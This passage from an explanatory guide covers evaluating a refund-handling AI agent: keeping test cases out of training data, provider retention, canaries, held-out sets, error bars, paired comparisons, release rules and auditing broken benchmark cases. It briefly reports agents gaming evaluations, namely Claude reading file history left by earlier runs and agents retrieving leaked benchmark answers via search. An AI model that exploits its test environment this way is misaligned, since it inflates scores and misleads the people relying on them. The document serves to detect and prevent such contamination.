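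The results are probably somewhat too favorable, because the team chose its settings using the same edge cases it used to measure those results. Reviewers also used different methods to check the old flags and the new ones. The severe failures were deliberately obvious, so the perfect score is little help in estimating how many subtler problems the evaluators now miss.

MagicSchool's edge cases once included random samples of real conversations. The team dropped the samples because real failures were too rare to affect the results and the samples seldom tested the failures the evaluators were meant to catch. Most judge calls were on answers that passed or produced false alarms. The team still uses feedback from users to find new kinds of failure, but acknowledges that its invented cases could miss some.

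That is a reasonable choice for testing whether a judge can recognise failures, because the test needs many of them, but it doesn't show how often the product fails. The invented retailer needs to know both, so it should test its judge on a sample with many bad answers and estimate the agent's pass rate from a random sample of live requests.

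## Keeping the suite out of training data and out of the system's reach

The invented retailer now has 300 cases with working graders. The results are meaningful only if the agent has to work out each answer, rather than recall it from training, as models do with leaked public benchmarks, or find it during the test. Repeated use can also make the scores misleading, even if nobody outside the team sees a case.

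### How private cases leak

Every test run sends the case to at least one outside company, unless the retailer runs its own models. The agent's model provider receives the customer's message, the order record and the policy. If the judge comes from another model family, a second provider receives the agent's answer and the rubric, which often reveals the correct decision. The model that simulates the customer may come from a third provider. Cases can also leak through people and the retailer's own systems.

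| Route | Safeguard | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider keeps requests or trains on them | Contract terms that forbid training and limit retention | The provider's software still reads the text, and a court may order the provider to keep it |
| A contractor or employee copies a case | Encrypted files, access only to the cases each person needs, and a record of who opened what | Someone with access can retype a case from memory |
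| The retailer publishes examples | Separate examples written for publication | Developers can still train on similar problems |
| The agent's fine-tuning data contains the original ticket | A list of source tickets to exclude | Similar tickets stay in the data |
| An engineer pastes a failed case into the agent's instructions | Engineers see only some of the cases | Those cases can still end up in the instructions |
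| The agent's search index contains the original ticket | A test copy of the index without it | Other documents may quote the ticket |

Test cases can leak into training data through the retailer's own systems, which is easy to overlook because live cases start as ordinary tickets. If the retailer fine-tunes its agent on last year's tickets, including the toaster dispute that became a test case, the agent may learn "refund refused, see photo" before the test begins. A search for matching wording would miss a colleague's summary of the dispute, so the retailer should exclude everything linked to the same order number from the training data.

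Contractors can also leak cases into training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists paid contractors, data-labelling services and other third parties among the sources of the model's training data. A freelancer who writes refund cases for the retailer might also write training examples for a model developer, and reuse an idea without thinking of it as a leak. The list also includes data from users who have agreed to let Anthropic train on it, so an employee could leak a case by trying it out in a personal account that allows training.

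### What providers keep

A provider that promises not to train on a suite may still store it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026 for its most capable models. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, then deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged content, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 article from deeplearning.ai, adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. A suite full of fraud attempts and hidden instructions may be more likely to be flagged than ordinary customer messages.

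According to the same article, OpenAI offers approved businesses zero data retention, which means it never logs their prompts and replies. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention because it had never held their data.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models under the 30-day rule. Eligible customers can temporarily use it with zero retention for internal business applications, which may not include an agent that serves the public. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. A company should check the terms for its exact model and platform, because they have changed several times since June.

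Some customers can manage the encryption keys for their retained data. Encryption protects the files if someone steals a laptop or copies a backup, but the model still needs readable text to answer a request, and so does software that scans stored requests for misuse.

### Marker strings

A canary is a long random string that a test's owner puts in every test file. Developers can search their data for the string and remove those files before training. The owner can also give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. Suppose the string has 32 characters, each chosen at random from 16 possibilities. The chance of guessing the last 16 is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 billion billion, so a model that completes the string has almost certainly been exposed to it.

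A model that fails to reproduce the string may still have been trained on the test cases. It may have seen the string too few times to memorise it, or somebody may have copied a case without the string. The harness also normally removes the string before a run, since an obvious test marker could change how the agent behaves. Text that leaks from a provider's logs would then not contain the string.

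The retailer can partly solve this by using details of the case as markers, such as an invented customer name and order number that appear nowhere else. It could also give each contractor a copy with a different order number to help trace a leak. But paraphrasing can remove these markers too, and a developer can still ignore them.

### Development cases and held-out cases

Engineers need to read failed cases to improve the agent, but its later success on those cases may only show that they fixed those particular problems. The retailer should divide its suite into development cases, which engineers can study freely, and a held-out set, which it keeps away from the people and processes that improve the agent. Each set could take half the cases of each kind. Cases with a common source, such as two that involve the same fraud trick by the same people, should go in the same set, because an engineer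 who studies one has nearly seen the other.

Using a held-out set to choose between versions of a system can inflate the winner's score, even if the set's text stays secret. Suppose the retailer writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions, each of which would handle 80% of requests correctly in the long run. It tests them all on the same 100 cases and keeps the highest scorer. The standard error of each score is √(0.80 × 0.20/100), or 4 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average, and there is a 94% chance that at least one will score 85% or more. The winner will still handle only 80% of requests correctly in use. If the versions tend to fail the same cases, their scores will vary less and the exaggeration will be smaller.

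Testing the winner once on 100 held-out cases would correct the error, because its score there would average 80%. But if the team is disappointed by the result and keeps writing new versions and testing them on the same cases, the error returns. If it tests 20 equally good versions this way and releases the one that scores highest, that version's expected score is back to 87%. This happens even if nobody reads a held-out case, because the team has kept the version that happened to suit those cases.

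The retailer can slow this wear by using the held-out set only for release decisions. Someone outside the agent's team should run it, record every use, and report only whether the version met the required standard. Even a yes or no gives the team some information, so the set will still wear out eventually. If engineers need to read a held-out failure to fix a serious fault, the retailer should move that case to the development set.

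### Answers the agent finds during a run

Keeping a case secret doesn't help if the agent can find the answer while it works. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the file history left by earlier runs. Anthropic recommends starting every run in a clean environment, so the refund agent's harness should clear temporary files and any memory the agent keeps between conversations, as well as restore the database. What earlier runs leave behind can also lower scores. For example, if they have used up the computer's memory, several later runs may all fail for that reason, regardless of the agent's ability.

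Agents that search the web can find published answers, as Anthropic's system card describes for BrowseComp, a public benchmark of 1,266 questions that require web browsing. In March 2026, the company reported that an improved detection program had flagged 11 unintended solutions in results from a group of Claude agents working together. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The agents still answered 8 correctly, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points, which would have been too harsh because an agent that finds a leaked answer might also have solved the problem. But rerunning only the flagged questions gives the agents a second attempt at them.

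On another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources of answers and had a second model read every transcript for signs of a leak. People then checked the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic counted the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. The improved program later found three more cases that this process had missed.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers on six medical benchmarks. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and page visits they could inspect. A judge model checked whether the retrieved text gave away the answer. On one benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

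The agent retrieved an explicit answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many websites have copied, but for only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, had the same problem, visiting pages that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

It is harder to tell how much the leaks raised scores. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's 24.83% on all 149 questions and its 20.78% on the 77 where no search result pointed to a suspicious site, but those 77 questions may have been harder. On MedMCQA, the score was higher on questions without suspicious results (90.24%) than on all questions (87.34%). The judge found explicit answers for only three of the 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions, which could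 add about 2 points at most.

The retailer should store reference answers, rubrics and old transcripts where the agent's account cannot open them. If the live agent can search the web, search should stay on during testing, because an agent without it is a different system. The harness can block pages that discuss the cases and log every page the agent opens.

Reviewers should also read some transcripts of successful runs, because a run that relied on a leaked answer looks like a success. One warning sign is that the system made the correct decision without looking at the evidence for it. If the evidence of fraud is a reused photograph, for example, code can flag any run in which the system refused the refund without opening the photograph. Some of these decisions will be lucky guesses, so a person has to read the flagged transcripts.

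### Does secrecy prevent saturation?

A private test can still saturate, meaning that it no longer distinguishes good systems from better ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. It found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advises against relying on private test sets alone.

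But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If the true share of saturated benchmarks were 48% among public ones and 24% among private ones, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private ones were saturated, which would look much like the public rate. The study is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference.

It also does not measure how fast benchmarks saturate. Akhtar and colleagues took one snapshot of the top five scores on each benchmark and calculated an index from 0 to 1:

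saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means that the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, even if the scores are not high. LiveBench, which adds new problems regularly, had an index of 0.99 although its leading models scored only about 79%.

The standard error in this formula is unusual because it uses the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues did this to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, therefore counts as having about 22. Its top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. Using all 500 items would give an index of about 0.14, or "low" saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full counts for every benchmark,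 only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking remained similar.

Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The link with size is partly built into the formula, because more items give a smaller standard error and so a lower index. The simple trend with age was not statistically significant, though age was one of the more consistent factors in their combined analysis. They suggest that developers gradually optimise for a fixed test, but acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause.

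Keeping cases private protects them from leaks, but a suite can also saturate because models have become good at the work. The retailer should therefore keep its cases private and also replace those that no longer separate one version from another.

### Publishing a test that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it converts the text into a large set of numbers and can answer from those numbers without rereading the text. They argue that training, by contrast, needs the text itself.

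The owner of a test would therefore run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the resulting numbers instead of the question. The answers would remain in plain text. Anyone who wanted to test another model would use a mathematical mapping to translate the numbers into that model's format. The method has three requirements:

- Recovering the original questions must be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile.
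- A model must give much the same answers from the numbers as from the text.
- The numbers must be translatable for other models.

The paper argues for the idea but does not test a complete system. Other researchers have recovered text from such numbers, although their attacks worked much less well on many newer model designs. The published data might also still be usable for training, because a developer could keep the numbers fixed and train a model to produce the published answers from them. Storage is a smaller problem. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 100,000 tokens of text would take 50 GB, or about 350 MB after compression.

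The method would not suit the refund agent. Al-Lawati and colleagues say it works best when each question is separate from its answer, and works poorly for long conversations and agents whose actions change what they see next. The tester also has to load the numbers into the model, which companies that rent a model through an ordinary commercial service usually cannot do.

### What secrecy costs outside checking

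Outsiders cannot easily check results from a private test. A trusted third party could run the test, but Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that this can limit how often developers test and disadvantage those with little money. Developers of commercial models also rarely want to hand over their models, and testing through a developer's own service exposes the questions to the developer.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another deeplearning.ai article, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined in June 2026 to run its verified ARC-AGI reasoning tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have retained the private questions for 30 days. The decision protected the questions but left the public without a verified score.

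Keeping a suite private can also hide its mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination. Outsiders can find such faults by reading a public test, but a private suite may have just as many and far fewer people looking for them.

The retailer can publish its coverage table, grading rules and a few specially written examples, and let an independent auditor read the real cases under a confidentiality agreement. Before testing, it can also publish a cryptographic hash of the suite, a short code calculated from the files that reveals nothing useful about the cases. Changing even one character of a case would almost certainly produce a different code, so the auditor can recalculate it later to confirm that the retailer did not alter the cases after seeing the results. The auditor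 still has to read the cases to judge whether they are any good, because the hash cannot show that.

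## How many cases and runs are needed

Even a sound, private suite only estimates how often an agent succeeds, because a different sample of cases would have given a somewhat different pass rate. The number of cases the invented retailer needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it wants to detect.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied standard methods from other sciences to language-model tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the cases in a suite as a random sample from a much larger population of possible cases. If n independent cases have a pass rate of p, then:

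standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate should contain the population's true rate about 95% of the time. The table shows this range for an agent that passes 80% of its cases.

| Cases | Standard error | 95% interval | Improvement the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 68.9% to 91.1% | 17 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74.5% to 85.5% | 10 points |
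| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% | 5 points |

The last column assumes that the old and new versions each run on their own sample of that size. It gives the true improvement that the test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equally good versions. A judge model's grading errors would add uncertainty.

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so a 30-point improvement needs roughly a hundredth as many cases as a 3-point one. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Anthropic's guide to testing agents recommends starting with 20 to 50 cases because it concerns larger differences.

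Early changes to an agent often have large effects. If giving the refund agent the full returns policy raises its pass rate from 40% to 70%, 50 cases will probably be enough to detect the improvement. A later change that raises the rate from 80% to 82% would add only one pass in 50 cases, which could easily happen by chance. Anthropic therefore says that mature agents may need larger suites.

The formula is unreliable for small suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that it usually makes error bars much too small when a suite has fewer than a few hundred cases. For example, if an agent passes 49 of 50 cases, the formula gives an interval from 94% to 102%. If it passes all 50, the standard error is zero, as though the retailer were certain that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval, a common alternative that most statistics software can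 calculate, runs from 89.5% to 99.6% for 49 passes in 50.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The retailer can detect smaller improvements by running both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version passes 160 of 200 cases (80%) and the new one passes 170 (85%).

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 154 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 16 | 24 |

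If the two versions had run on separate samples, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200), or 3.8 points. But both versions got the same verdict on 178 of the cases, so the difference depends only on the 22 that changed. These make up 11% of the suite, and the paired standard error is:

√((share of cases that changed − difference²)/n) = √((0.11 − 0.05²)/200) = 2.3 points

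The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.5 to 9.5 points with pairing and −2.4 to 12.4 points without it. An unpaired comparison would need about 535 cases per version to give the same precision.

Because only 22 verdicts changed, the retailer should also use McNemar's exact test, which calculates how often 22 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 6. The result is 5.2%, just above the usual 5% limit, whereas the approximate method gives about 3%. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, uses the exact test for the same reason and reports how many results changed, so readers can see how few cases a difference depends on. The refund agent has probably improved, but the evidence is borderline. The retailer would need about 340 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of this size.

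In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired tests.) Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably.

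### Cases that share a source

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Ten disputes from one customer are not independent, because they may share an address, a courier and a writing style. An agent that mishandles one is more likely to mishandle the others. The same is true of questions about a single document and fraud cases based on a single trick.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

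design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on cases from the same source. Suppose the retailer takes 200 cases from 50 customers, four from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 200 cases give about as much information as 105 independent ones. At an 80% pass rate, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 3.9 percentage points.

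The effect can be much larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with arithmetic problems made by changing details in fixed templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified because problems from the same software project have much less in common, with a correlation of about 0.04, compared with 0.74 for arithmetic problems from the same template.

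Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate how closely verdicts from the same source agree. On one reading test with many questions per passage, clustered errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. But methods that rely only on the tested cases work badly when there are few sources. Qiu tried a related method on 40 problems from two software projects, and its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With a single project, the intervals never contained the true score, because the method couldn't estimate how much projects differ from only one.

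Earlier results can supply the missing information. Qiu used ten previous systems' results on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much more a typical new system's scores would vary if the test were concentrated on a few projects. The predictions were within 3% when the test used two or more projects. The retailer could likewise estimate ρ from earlier versions of its agent, but taking only one case from each customer is simpler.

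### More cases or more runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much scores vary from run to run by running three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, ten times per configuration. The gap between each configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Scores still varied when it was set to zero, partly because of tiny numerical differences in how computers run the models. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. It then searched a single file in the run that failed and a whole directory in the run that succeeded. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the system under test. The retailer should test its agent at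 the temperature it uses with customers.

Repeating each case reduces this noise, but it does not replace testing more cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M cases with N runs each:

standard error² = (variance between cases)/M + (average variance within a case)/(M × N)

More cases reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the one on the right. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the cases, which makes the variance between cases 1/12 and the average variance within a case 1/6. The retailer could then spend 1,000 runs in several ways:

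| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 points |

A total of 1,000 runs gives the most precise result when each run uses a different case, but writing a case usually costs far more than running it again. If the retailer has only 200 cases, going from one run per case to five lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 2.4 points, and more runs can't bring it below 2.0.

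Treating every run as a new case makes the result look much more precise than it is. In a simulation with 20 cases and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

The right error bar also depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More runs can make the estimate for the fixed set as precise as needed, but they cannot show how the agent would do on other questions. When NIST tested 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. The retailer wants to know about future customers, so it needs the error bar for the wider population. For the benchmark's 500 fixed problems alone,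 Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine repeats of the benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

### Succeeding once or every time

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Two measures summarise this:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k runs succeed.

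If each run of a case succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k for that case is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The suite's score on either metric is the average over its cases. Milletarì and Kundu stress applying the formulas to each case before averaging, because applying them to the overall pass rate generally gives a different answer.

Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of passing each case. A second agent always passes half of the cases and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others. Both have an average pass rate of 75%.

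| | Pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance on every case | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Half the cases always pass, half have a 50% chance | 75% | 94% | 56% |

Cubing the overall pass rate would give 42% for both agents and hide the difference between them. That difference matters because engineers can focus on half of the second agent's cases but would have to look for a more general fault in the first agent.

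With a limited number of runs, testers can estimate pass^3 by taking every possible group of three runs and calculating the share in which all three passed. If a case passes four of five runs, four of the ten possible groups contain only passes, so the estimate is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% pass rate would give 51%, but this method overstates consistency on average.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every problem had been equally hard for it, those last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so its successes were concentrated on certain problems.

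Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as when a programmer can discard four bad drafts and keep the fifth. It recommends pass^k where users need consistent behaviour. The refund agent cannot take back money it has sent to a fraudster, so the retailer should use pass^k to check its consistency. To forecast how many requests will fail, the retailer should use the ordinary pass rate, because each customer's request normally gets one attempt.

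An agent can become more consistent without becoming able to do more. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on about 500 business tasks. Its average pass rate rose in all five business areas, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes. In banking support, the pass rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those declines were probably due to chance.

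### Failures too rare to appear

A suite may contain no examples of a serious failure that the agent sometimes makes. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

| Cases without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
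| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

If the refund agent makes no payment before an identity check in 100 suspicious requests, the true rate of such payments could still be as high as 3%, or 12 of the 400 suspicious requests it receives each month. The retailer should base its decision on that upper bound, not on the observed rate of zero. *NeutronGym* also uses an upper bound when it checks whether a fixed answer could pass too many of its tasks.

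Running the 100 cases five times each does not lower the bound to 3/500. The extra runs would reveal a fault that occurs at random on any request, but not one triggered by a trick that none of the 100 cases contains.

Testing for failures that nobody has specified in advance takes even more data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) set its decision rule before the test. If no new type of failure appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples, the researchers would conclude that every new type had a rate below about 0.003%. This bound is higher than the 0.0004% that the 3/n rule would give for a failure that never appeared, because the study allowed up to nine occurrences of each type and as many as ten new types.

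### A release rule for the refund agent

A simple release rule might accept a new version if its pass rate is no more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) simulated this rule for versions whose true pass rate was 5 points lower. The rule released 42% of them with a 20-case suite and 29% with a 200-case suite.

The IT company where Zeloni and colleagues work uses a more cautious system with clients. Certain critical failures always block a release, and a person decides when evidence is missing. The system also estimates the probability that the new version is more than 3 points worse, and compares that probability with thresholds recorded in advance. In the simulation, the statistical part of this system still released 22% to 35% of the worse versions. With 200 cases, it also held back 24% of versions that were no worse.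 No rule can make up for too few cases, though a paired test might do better than this method, which treats the two versions' results as unpaired.

The invented retailer wants the new agent to decide correctly "at least as often" as the current one. No test can prove this exactly, because even two equally good versions will usually produce an interval that extends below zero. The retailer therefore has to choose how large a loss it could accept. Using its assumed costs, a 3-point drop on routine requests would cost $10,800 a month, and a 5-point drop on suspicious ones would cost $10,000. It adopts these as its margins and writes down the following rule before the test:

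1. **Identity.** Any payment before a successful identity check blocks the release, whatever the other results.
2. **Routine requests.** Both versions run once on the same 400 held-out cases. The lower 95% bound on the change in pass rate must be above −3 points.
3. **Signs of fraud.** Both versions run five times on the same 200 held-out cases. The lower 95% bound on the change in average pass rate must be above −5 points.

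Disputed requests would have their own margin, set in the same way. Each lower bound is the observed change minus 1.645 standard errors, because the retailer is only testing whether the new version is worse.

The rule needs many more cases than the 50 of each kind now in the held-out set. Suppose two equally good versions would get different verdicts on 6% of routine cases. With 50 cases, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the lower bound would typically be about −5.7 points, so an equally good version would usually fail. With 400 cases, it would pass about 80% of the time. Routine live cases are plentiful, so this increase is feasible.

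Fraud cases cost more, but running each one several times can reduce the number needed. Suppose verdicts differ on 20% of them, and three quarters of that variation comes from inconsistency between runs. The retailer would then need about 500 cases with one run each, or about 200 with five runs each. At its earlier cost estimate, 150 more expert cases would cost about $21,000 in staff time. An equally good version would have about an 80% chance of passing each of the two comparisons, and about a 64% chance of passing both. If the retailer finds that too low, it needs more cases or wider margins.

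Suppose the results are as follows:

| Kind of request | Old pass rate | New pass rate | Standard error of the change | Lower bound | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95.0% | 95.25% | 1.2 points | −1.7 points | −3 points |
| Signs of fraud | 60% | 58% | 2.0 points | −5.3 points | −5 points |

The new version passes on routine requests but not on suspicious ones, so the retailer does not release it. If results on disputed requests were unchanged, an average weighted by traffic would have risen slightly and hidden the problem. The test has not ruled out an unacceptable loss on suspicious requests, though it does not prove that the new version is worse.

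The retailer should not rerun the same cases until the version passes, or stop the test early when the results look good. Kotawala notes that checking results repeatedly requires a stricter threshold. The retailer can instead improve the agent or write new fraud cases, then run a new test, again under a rule it sets in advance.

Even if the identity check succeeds in all 200 fraud cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.5%, or six suspicious requests a month. Halving that bound would take another 200 cases. It would take less work to program the refund tool to reject any payment that does not follow a successful identity check.

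## Auditing, revising and retiring cases

The release rule treats every failed run as the agent's fault, which is wrong if the case is faulty. Running the case more often doesn't help, because a broken case tends to produce the same wrong result each time. Checking cases before use catches many faults but not all. Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of 89 computer tasks, its developers had people and language models review it and tried to cheat its tests. Within months, more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were open, and an audit led to repairs in 28 of the 89 tasks (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks as Software*).

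### Signs of a broken case

| Sign | Likely fault | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No system ever passes | The grader rejects correct answers, or the case lacks a necessary fact | The case is very hard |
| The reference answer fails | Data, tools or software have changed, or the grader is wrong | The reference answer is wrong |
| Scores jump after a change to the harness | The old harness caused failures, for example with a short time limit | The new harness gives answers away |
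| Weaker systems beat stronger ones | The grader penalises correct behaviour | Chance |

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent handles bookings for a simulated customer. They looked for cases that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for cases that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They also checked all 50 cases by hand and judged 25 faulty. In nine of these, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grader.

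When Kirgis and colleagues left out the faulty cases, the average share of cases that agents passed in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents passed only about 2% of the faulty cases in all five runs. But agents might have scored below 40% on repaired versions of those cases, which could also be harder than the rest.

Anthropic describes a grading error that penalised models for following instructions. In several of METR's tasks, the instructions were to aim for a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Claude aimed for the stated score and lost marks, while models that ignored the target did better.

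Reversals also happen by chance. If one agent has an 80% chance of passing a case and another has a 60% chance, the weaker agent will pass more of its five runs about 14% of the time. The invented retailer would therefore see about 14 reversals in 100 such cases even if none of the cases were flawed, so it should start with cases where several strong agents do worse than weak ones. Experts can still use unusual statistics to find flawed questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used them to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

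A case that worked last year can break without anyone editing it. Twelve of the 28 repaired Terminal-Bench tasks had problems because software packages, websites or other outside services had changed. Rerunning the reference answers on a schedule catches most of these faults before they affect a comparison.

A jump in scores after a harness change is harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original, most of the gap disappeared, so it had come mainly from Terminus-2 being slower. Whether the original limit was a fault depends on what the scores are meant to show. The retailer's customers won't wait an hour for a reply, so its suite should keep a time limit that matches the live service.

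### What OpenAI found in two coding benchmarks

The most detailed evidence on faulty cases comes from two audits that OpenAI published in 2026. The two benchmarks audited both grade a model's code with tests hidden from the model.

Some of these tests were overly strict. One SWE-bench Verified problem is to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked behavior that the problem description left out. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

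Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they accept incomplete or wrong work. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from another benchmark's team, gives an extreme example in which τ-bench once counted empty replies as successes. In the refund suite, a grader would be too weak if it checked for a $45 refund but not for a second refund.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
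|---|---|---|
| Date of the audit's publication | 23 February 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Problems in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Problems reviewed | 138 that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers for each problem | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers for each problem |
| Problems judged faulty | 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 200 by the agents and researcher, 249 by the engineers (27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark) |

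In 2024, three experts independently screened each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems for faults, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 and still found overly strict tests in 35.5%, unstated requirements in 18.8% and other faults in 5.1%.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 hard problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. Faulty tests are one reason a model fails, so the figure should not be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500, but the audit did not cover the other 362. o3 usually passed those problems, so overly strict tests are probably rarer among them. Weak tests could be more common, because they make a problem easier to pass.

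OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Engineers reviewed the problems that a filter had flagged, judging each one before they saw the filter's analysis. The fault they named most often was weak tests, which they found in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The true share of broken problems may be above 30%, because nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter did not flag.

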